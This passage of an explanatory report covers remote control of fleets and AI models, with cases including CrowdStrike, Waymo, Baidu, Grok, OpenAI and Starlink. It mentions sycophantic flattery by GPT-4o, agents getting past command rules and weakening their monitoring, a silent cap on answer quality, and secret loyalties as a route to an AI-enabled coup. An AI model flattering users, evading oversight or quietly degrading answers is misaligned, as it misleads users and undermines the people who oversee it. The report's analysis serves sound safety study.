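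The known cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. People noticed NotPetya within hours because it wrecked computers. The attackers at ASUS and SolarWinds chose their targets carefully and went undetected for months, and quieter attackers may never have been caught. Evidence is often missing even after an attack is discovered. SolarWinds still didn't know how the intruders had first got in, and GAO found that federal agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited what investigators could collect.

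A forged safety rule might leave even less evidence. Investigators could estimate the number of SolarWinds victims because infected computers contacted the attackers' servers, but a car with an altered speed limit doesn't need to contact any server. To find the change, an investigator would have to compare the rule on the car with the one the company meant to send, using a record that the intruder couldn't also have edited.

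## Fleet-wide failures with no attacker

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, though nobody had forged or tampered with it. The update was for Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of a break-in. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

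The faulty file was a rule update. Falcon's main program, which CrowdStrike calls the sensor, can compare activity on a computer with patterns that suggest an attack. The company sends new patterns in separate files, so it can react to a new threat without changing the sensor's code. These files update the sensor roughly as a street closure notice updates a robotaxi.

### How a missing value crashed the computers

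In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to the sensor to detect attackers who misuse the channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type's definition listed 21 values that a rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch had no effect for months. Every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard there. The company released four such rules in March and April, and all of them worked.

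On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more, and one of them did test the 21st value. The company's checking program approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20 and read the memory just past the end of the list. It treated the contents as the address of the missing value, but the address was invalid. In an ordinary program this error might have closed only that program, but this part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

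CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that came online later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. The number of working Windows sensors didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29, about ten days after the release.

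The defences against thieves would not have helped, because the file was genuine, independent builds of it would have matched, and several signers who relied on the same checking program would all have approved it. The case also weakens the assumption that a rule is safe if the device already reads its format, since the sensor had read four earlier files in this format without trouble.

### Why the rules went to everyone at once

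CrowdStrike already released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to rules, so a customer who had kept an older sensor could still receive the July 19 file immediately if the sensor was recent enough to have the new rule type.

Neither of the company's reports says outright why rules skipped the stages. The preliminary review says the rules exist to respond to threats "at operational speed", and that CrowdStrike released the July rules because it trusted its checking program, a stress test in March, and the earlier successful releases. But the stress test and the earlier rules had all used a wildcard in the 21st position, so they didn't show whether a rule without one would work.

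In the weeks after the crash, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It began testing every new rule, not just the first of each type. New rules now go through a staged rollout, as sensor code already did. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the code.

Customers can now choose when and where to install new rules, which gives them some power to block a bad one. But a hospital that delays every rule by a day is unprotected for that day against attacks the new rules would have caught. The next section covers faulty rule changes at companies that run AI models.

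### What a staged rollout can catch

Suppose a company has 10,000 robotaxis. It installs an update on 10 cars and waits one day, expands the group to 100 cars and waits two days, expands it to 1,000 and waits four days, and then updates the rest. If the update stops every car that installs it, the company loses the use of 10 cars instead of 10,000.

Finding rarer faults takes more car-days (the number of cars in the trial multiplied by the number of days). If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 car-days, the chance of seeing it at least once in N car-days is 1 − 0.999^N. The table gives this chance for each stage, along with the chance for a fault 100 times as rare.

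| Cars with the update | Days | Car-days | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 98% | 4% |

The more common fault would almost certainly appear before the full release, though probably not until the third stage. The rarer one would probably pass through all three stages undetected and then affect one car about every ten days. A company needs about three times as many car-days as the average gap between cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault. For the rarer fault, that is 300,000 car-days, or a month of driving by the whole fleet.

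These figures assume that somebody recognises the fault when it happens and that the trial cars meet the same conditions as the others. A ten-car trial in Phoenix won't reveal a fault that appears only in snow, nor will it show whether a street closure works if none of the cars goes near the closed street.

### When the danger is already on the road

The same seven-day trial can cause harm if the update repairs something dangerous. Suppose the old software causes one serious crash in every 10,000 car-days, or about one a day across the fleet. During the trial, 9,990 cars run the old software on the first day, 9,900 on each of the next two days, and 9,000 on each of the last four. Over those 65,790 car-days, the company should expect six or seven crashes that releasing a working repair immediately would have prevented.

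However, an immediate release exposes the whole fleet to any mistake in the repair. Suppose a bad repair sent to every car would do as much harm as 100 crashes, and that a trial would reveal it in the first 10 cars. Releasing at once is then better only if the chance of a bad repair is below about 6.6%. If the original danger is a tenth as likely, the limit falls to about 0.66%. In an emergency the company has to guess both the danger and the chance of a mistake, perhaps within a few hours.

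A rule can be released in much quicker stages than code because the cars don't have to be parked to receive it. The company could send it to 10 cars for five minutes, to 1,000 for another ten, and then to the rest. The fleet drives about 100 car-days in those 15 minutes, which adds only a 1% chance of a crash at the rate above. CrowdStrike's file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind, so a trial this short would probably have caught it. Urgency therefore justifies shortening the stages but rarely skipping them.

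### Restricting first and repairing later

A company can also send every car a simple restriction at once, then take its time testing the repair. Waymo did this in both of the recalls described earlier. While the cars are off the freeway, a slow rollout of the repair costs the company fares but exposes nobody to the fault.

The freeway repair didn't end the problem, and more of Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in the following months. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order also followed a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. According to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations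 across its markets* (2026), it covers testing as well as passenger service. (A later section covers California's powers over robotaxi fleets.)

By November 17 Waymo had paused freeway rides everywhere, although the California DMV's restriction applied only in that state. The company had allowed freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so its decision changed the driving rules for its cars in four states. The cars kept working on ordinary streets, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists would continue.

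It was the second freeway halt of the year, and both times Waymo stopped freeway service before it had a working repair. The second time, as many as six days passed between California's order and the pause in other markets. If cars in Phoenix ran the same software as cars in San Francisco, they were presumably just as likely to misread a construction zone during those days. Waymo can change a map much faster than that, so the delay probably came from making the decision, not from the update channel.

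Closing freeways is a fairly safe restriction because the cars can still use other roads. A restriction that makes cars stop in place is much more dangerous.

### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026).

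Police said nobody was injured, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Nobody at customer service answered his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car mentioned a "network issue". His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

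Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A July commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states this explanation as fact and says the lost connection triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was, but it gives no source.

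Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its investigation's findings. As of early September, Baidu still hadn't disclosed what went wrong, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial technology site FintecDaily. None of these accounts mentions an update as the cause. The stoppage shows that a shared system can halt many cars at once, but the public evidence doesn't show whether anyone had changed anything beforehand.

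If Zhu is right, the failure would also have made the cars harder to fix remotely, because a car that can't reach its operator can't receive an update from it. Apollo Go staff had to go to the scene along with the police.

In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles across the industry. According to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), companies couldn't add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, which relied on unnamed sources. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a later Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reports that regulators finished a safety review of the industry in late June and that permits then gradually resumed.

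Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan over the summer, mostly in suburban districts with lighter traffic. In August the company updated the risk notice in its booking app. FintecDaily reports that the notice lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

According to the Phoenix commentary, a draft national safety standard would require a car to handle on its own a weak connection or the loss of remote help. A car that meets this standard should be able to reach the roadside without instructions. That would reduce the harm from a broken link, but not from a bad rule already stored on the car.

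### Stopping without an order

A fleet can also stop when its central system is working. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars halted at intersections. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) attributes the halts to the cars' safety protocols. If that is right, Waymo didn't need to send a stop order, because cars with the same rule met the same condition at the same time.

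The Next Web (2026) calls this kind of risk "correlated failure". Human drivers at a dark traffic light make different decisions, some of them bad, but they rarely all stop and stay stopped. A rule that is sensible for one car can block a city when hundreds of cars follow it at once. Testing the rule on ten cars may not reveal the problem, because ten stopped cars cause little congestion.

### How many stalled cars would freeze Manhattan

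*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many cars would have to stop at once to bring Manhattan to a standstill. The paper is about hacking, but the calculation doesn't depend on why the cars stopped, so it applies equally to a faulty update.

They first simulated a three-lane road on which cars follow one another and change lanes realistically, then stopped cars at random. In about 85% of the simulations, which ranged from a few stalled cars to all of them, traffic stopped completely. This was usually because stalled cars happened to stand side by side across every lane, too close together for another car to pass between them, rather than because a jam slowly built up behind them.

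The chance of such a blockage depends on the length of the road, L, the number of lanes, ℓ, and the number of stalled cars per kilometre in each lane, ρ. If s is the smallest gap that lets a car through, the chance that two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together is

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L),

and the chance that the road is blocked is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^((Lρ)^ℓ).

Vivek and colleagues set s at 14 metres, measured between the centres of the two cars. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, q is then about 2.8%. With six stalled cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs that could block the road. The chance that none of them does is 0.972^36, or about 36%, so the chance of a blockage is about 64%. With a third lane and six more stalled cars, the chance of a blockage falls to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up.

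Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan's streets. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into disconnected pieces. Above 20, almost every road was blocked. The breaking point corresponds to about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads bumper to bumper, or about 30% of those on the road in moderate traffic.

At rush hour, a smaller share of stopped cars is enough to cause citywide disruption because more cars are on the road. The paper estimates that each of the four largest carmakers accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If all the cars from one of them stopped at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be more than 40%, and with two carmakers it would exceed 95%. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*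 (2019), stopping 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and stopping 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

More than 95% of the street network stayed open when fewer than about 2,500 cars stalled. But in one simulation, 2,500 stalled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Waymo had just over 3,000 cars across six cities in early 2026, so stopping all of them would probably have caused local jams without disconnecting any city's street network. An update that stopped every recent car from a large carmaker would be much more dangerous than one that stopped today's robotaxis.

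Several assumptions make the threshold look too high. The main calculation treats each road as either open or blocked. It leaves out traffic that spills from blocked roads into open ones, panic, and passengers who get out and walk in the road. It places the stalled cars at random, although an attacker could pick bridges and major junctions. Manhattan's grid offers many alternative routes, so the researchers expect cities such as Boston, Atlanta and Los Angeles to be more vulnerable.

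Other assumptions instead increase the predicted disruption. The simulated cars stop where they are, as the cars in Wuhan did. A fleet whose cars pull over would leave more lanes open. Nobody in the simulation tows or pushes cars out of the way either, so the results describe the first minutes after a stoppage better than the following day. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real event of this size to check their predictions against.

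One proposal is to divide connected vehicles among separate networks. If Manhattan had 20 networks, each serving 5% of its connected vehicles, a break-in to any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of cutting the borough's streets into disconnected pieces. Separate networks would give less protection against a manufacturer's mistake, since the manufacturer could send the same faulty file through all 20 at once. To limit that damage, it would have to update the networks at different times.

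## Changes to the rules of AI models run by their providers

CrowdStrike's faulty rule had to reach each customer's computer before it could do harm. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model's rules for every customer without sending out a file. The exception is customers who host the model themselves, and a later section covers one such case.

### Five layers a provider can change

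Users can see a change to the system prompt only if the provider publishes the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the history of the prompts for its chat service. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison arranged them so that readers can compare one version with the next. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared providers in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts but found no transparency about the prompts of Google DeepMind's and Meta's leading models.

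Filters check requests and answers. For Anthropic's Fable 5 model, they include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests for restricted biology work, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filters also read files and web search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 as identical apart from Fable's safeguards. If so, Anthropic offers one model under two sets of rules and can change how they differ without retraining the model.

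Routing sends a request to a different model. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, according to an Anthropic support page. In conversations with Opus 5 itself, users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

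Fable 5's system card, a document published with the model, said that Anthropic would apply one of these limits without notifying the user. The company would "limit effectiveness" on some requests about developing advanced language models. A customer who read the card would have known the rule existed, but not whether it had weakened a particular answer. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

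New weights can change almost anything about a model, including its tone, and the product may keep the same name.

The bluntest layer is account access, which determines who can use a model at all. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Access returned on July 1, after the government lifted the order.

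| Layer | How fast a change can take effect | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Within hours (OpenAI changed one late on a Sunday night) | Everyone, if the provider publishes the text |
| Filters | In principle, from the next request | Users see a block or notice, but not the full criteria |
| Routing | In principle, from the next request | Users, if the provider labels the answer |
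| New weights | About a day or two, after weeks or months of training | Users may notice different behaviour |
| Account access | The same day | Everyone who loses access |

### Three changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on the social network X. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored some sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled three months later. The Future of Life Institute describes the result as political censorship.

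At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The bot returned to normal after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

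xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. It did not disclose who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* pointed out, or how that person had been able to make the change. Its remedies suggest that it suspected an employee. Grok also later cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If that is right, either the change was broader than xAI's first statement suggested, or an instruction about one topic had affected answers about another.

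IT-Online quotes xAI's three promises. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review. It would also have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that the automatic systems missed.

About seven weeks later, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that accidentally brought back old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it, and said it would publish the new prompt.

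The July incident was an early test of all three promises. This time the update changed code that fed instructions to the bot, rather than the prompt itself. Either xAI's new checks didn't cover that code, or a reviewer missed the problem. As for monitoring, xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the bot apparently stayed online for at least about three hours after xAI noticed them.

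The instructions that xAI blamed included a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that updating the public copy by hand was inadequate, and recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

xAI did keep publishing. By November 2025 its public collection covered several versions of Grok, the bot on X, and text that it adds to requests from outside programmers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The collection was still public in May 2026, when SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* listed it. But nothing ties the published text to the text on xAI's servers. With a transparency log, a device can refuse a rule that isn't in the log, whereas a Grok user has to trust that xAI has posted the right file. Willison could spot the missing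 line only because xAI had quoted it. Companies report the changes they choose to report, so nobody outside can count the prompt changes that went wrong without attracting attention.

### An approved update that flattered users

OpenAI had to withdraw an update it released in April 2025, even though the update had gone through the company's normal approval process. The update gave new weights to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

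OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new score and the other changes had each looked useful on their own. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

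The update did well in a trial with a small number of users and in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed their impressions, but later called this "the wrong call".

The trial resembled the first stage of a staged rollout, but a larger trial would probably not have helped. The earlier robotaxi calculation assumed that somebody would recognise a fault when it appeared. But OpenAI judged this update partly by whether users liked it, and users liked being flattered, so a larger trial might only have made the company more confident in the update.

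The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid new problems. As with Waymo's recalls, a quick rule change limited the harm while the company prepared a slower repair.

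OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, test for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The same people still decide whether a concern is serious enough to do that. OpenAI is unusually frank in the post about overruling the testers, but this is its own account, and it doesn't include the test results or identify who made the decision.

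### Central rules for coding agents at work

A coding agent usually runs on an employee's computer, while the model behind it runs on the provider's servers. Employers can now centrally set rules for the agents on all their staff's machines. For example, they can forbid an agent to read certain files, or stop employees from letting it run commands without asking permission.

The table follows the vendors' documentation: Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* for Codex (as of June 2026), and GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* for Copilot.

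| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Owners of the organisation's account | The organisation's administrators | Enterprise owners |
| When a change arrives | At the next start, or within about an hour | Immediately, according to OpenAI | Within about an hour, or at the next start or sign-in |
| Can an employee's own settings override it? | No, with a few exceptions | Not if it is a requirement; employees can change defaults during a session | No, for the settings it covers |
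| What happens if the settings server is unreachable | The agent uses the last saved rules, or starts without them if it has none | The agent uses a valid saved copy, or starts without the rules if it has none | Rules already on the device still apply |

Some machines may follow the old rules for a while after a change, even though OpenAI says changes apply "immediately," because Codex uses any saved copy of the rules that hasn't expired.

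An employer can make Claude Code refuse to start until it has fetched fresh rules. This prevents anyone from working under old or missing rules, but it also prevents them from starting the agent when Anthropic's server is unreachable. The designer of a robotaxi faces the same choice when the car's update information expires. GitHub also takes the strict option when an employer's list of approved outside tools is malformed or Copilot can't verify it. Copilot then blocks those tools, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026).

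Administrators can also override one another. A company may set rules on Anthropic's server while its IT department installs others directly on laptops. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, Claude Code by default follows the server's rules and ignores most of those on the laptop, even if the server sets only one minor option. Codex instead uses the laptop's rules for anything the server doesn't set. Copilot allows an outside tool only if every applicable set of rules permits it, and enterprise owners can let individual teams add their own lists of allowed and banned tools in addition to the central list.

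This arrangement gives a lot of power to a few accounts. Someone who took over an owner's account at a company that uses Claude Code could send every developer a setting that runs a command on their computer. Anthropic guards against this by asking each employee to approve such settings, and Claude Code closes if the employee refuses. But automated runs can't show this request, so they apply the setting for that run without approval. Written instructions to the agent needed approval in earlier versions but no longer do, so Anthropic's updates to the program can change what employees get to approve.

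GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes how Copilot's central rules can be kept in a file in a private code repository. A company could require a second employee to approve each change to that file, much as threshold signing requires a second key. Anthropic offers its customers a log of who changed the settings, with references to the old and new values. The log helps a customer investigate a change afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

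Determined employees can get around some of these controls. Anthropic calls its server-managed rules "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Employees can bypass them without administrator rights on a laptop that their employer doesn't manage, and Claude Code doesn't fetch them if it is pointed at another provider's server. An agent can also get past a rule that is written too narrowly. A rule that forbids running the download program curl doesn't match if the agent writes out the program's full file path, so Anthropic recommends blocking the network connection as well. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

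### Could a few insiders direct every copy?

A provider's rules reach more people than an employer's because they apply to everyone who uses the model, not just one organization's staff. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this kind of control over AI could one day let a small group seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of people such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

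The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the report it published, names the most likely plotters as leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It describes three dangers. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. A few people could also keep the most powerful abilities for themselves.

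Insiders would change different layers of the provider's system depending on their goal. Making an AI workforce openly loyal needs only a change of instructions. A secret loyalty would be harder to detect in the weights, because nobody can simply read it there, and every copy of the model would carry it. Insiders could also keep an ability for themselves by using the model without filters while leaving the filters on for everyone else.

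Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They ask governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Davidson also discusses better cybersecurity and publishing the specification for how a model should behave.

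The 2025 incidents show how hard some of this would be. xAI required prompt changes to be reviewed, but one person got around the requirement. OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic model. Outsiders can compare a model with a published specification, but they still have to notice when the two differ.

Users and staff might not expose a secret change to a model's rules. Grok's users spotted the May change within hours, but it was crude and appeared in public. A secret loyalty might affect a model's behavior only in a rare situation that no user or tester had tried. Staff could report a plot, though a company that gives more of its work to AI has fewer employees in a position to see one. Even when employees raise a concern, managers can overrule it, as OpenAI's did over a much smaller matter.

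Another objection is that rival AI systems, or other countries, would resist. This objection is more convincing if a government's army, police and ministries use models from different companies. If they all depend on one provider, a single change could affect all of them, which is why Davidson and colleagues recommend using several providers. That protection would be weaker if the providers shared a supplier whose compromised software reached them all.

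The most direct objection to the proposed safeguards is that sharing powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it. Anthropic put filters on Fable 5 because it feared that wide access to the model's biology skills could be catastrophic. Giving several independent bodies access to the unfiltered model would make it harder for one company's leaders to monopolise it, but staff at each body could then misuse it or lose control of their accounts.

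## Disputes over remote disablement and withheld updates

The people who control a fleet sometimes disagree with the people who depend on it. In the disputes below, somebody disabled machines remotely, restricted where people could use them, had the means to withhold what the machines needed, or tried to compel a company to sign a change. Court papers and uncontested statements document some of these events. The evidence for others comes from journalists' unnamed sources, and the accused party denies several of them.

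### Farm machines locked from afar

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership and shipped machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, only to find that they had been locked remotely. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, attributes this account to a Ukrainian businessman. The trade magazine Farm Equipment repeated CNN's figures of 27 stolen machines worth almost $5 million, and the German broadcaster DW also relied on CNN's source, so these reports do not independently confirm the lock.

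Accounts differ on who sent the command. Farm Equipment says the dealer, Agrotek, sent it, while Telishevska's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* says the owners did. The dealer and the owners may be the same company, since the machines came from the dealer's premises. It isn't clear which system carried the command or whether Deere had to help.

The lock is easy to defend as theft protection, because a combine harvester that won't start is worth much less to a thief, and its rightful owner has already lost the use of it. But the same command would also stop a farmer who had fallen behind on payments or quarrelled with the dealer. The Melitopol case alerted farmers to the possibility that a tractor could be locked after it was sold, though it isn't evidence that anyone can do this, because the machines there were apparently still dealer stock.

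### What the John Deere settlement changes

American farmers' main complaint against Deere is about repairs. A tractor that stops because of an electronic fault stays stopped until somebody with the right software clears it. The FTC, the US competition regulator, says that Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines, and that it used to give this software only to authorised dealers. The FTC and five states sued Deere in January 2025. Deere called the lawsuit baseless (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

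The two sides settled on July 8, 2026. Their proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in a federal court in Illinois, would require Deere for ten years to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools its dealers get. The tools would have to be able to reprogram a machine's computers, install wireless updates, and disable or reset any electronic lock when a repair requires it. By the end of 2026 they would also have to work offline, which should make it harder for Deere to block a repair by refusing a connection.

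Under the order, Deere keeps its access to the machines and doesn't have to hand over its signing keys, and the repair software still checks who is using it. An unnamed company that supplies some of Deere's engines must approve several of the tools for those engines before Deere can release them, so a supplier that most farmers have never dealt with can delay their repairs.

The order covers only owners in the United States, and Deere admits no wrongdoing. A judge had not yet approved the settlement that summer, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, but Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime. In April the company had also agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers. RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million “Right to Repair” Settlement* described that deal as moving towards final approval, but it had met opposition by early July, according to *Deere’s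 FTC Settlement Not a ‘Decisive Loss’*.

### Starlink in Ukraine in 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects small dishes on the ground to thousands of satellites. SpaceX divides its coverage into hexagonal cells and can switch each one on or off from its offices. Users cannot refuse the change because they don't have to install anything, as with an AI model on a provider's server. Reuters (2025) reported that Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025.

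The first dispute concerned Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage there turned off in September 2022 to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that coverage had never been on, and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from activating the service there without government approval, according to Snopes (2023).

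According to Musk, SpaceX withheld a service rather than disabling one. The difference matters for judging his conduct, but the Ukrainian forces had no connection either way. US senators asked why a company owner had made the decision. Senator Jack Reed told Fortune (2023) that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security.

Reuters later reported a separate, more serious incident. Three people familiar with the order said that on or around September 30, 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position as a result, though Ukraine later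 retook the area.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but didn't identify an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company would never do such a thing. Several people near the front independently described an outage to Reuters, one saying it lasted several hours and another several days. Their accounts support the claim that the service failed, but not the claim that Musk ordered the outage. At the time, nobody who lost the connection could tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision at SpaceX.

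SpaceX's power to restrict Ukraine's use of Starlink is better documented than the Kherson order. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that SpaceX had taken steps to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks, but she didn't explain what those steps were.

### A whitelist and a speed limit

Russian troops were using Starlink too, although SpaceX has no licence to operate in Russia. In early February 2026 they lost access, and only Ukrainians could use the service at the front, according to Il Post's *L'esercito russo non ha più Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry was verifying terminals and adding them to a whitelist of devices allowed to connect. The ministry updated the list once a day, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

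A whitelist is more precise than switching off a cell, because it can allow one terminal in a trench and block another. It also blocks unlisted terminals by default, whereas terminals previously worked unless SpaceX blocked them. A Ukrainian unit with a newly donated terminal may therefore have to wait for the next update to use it.

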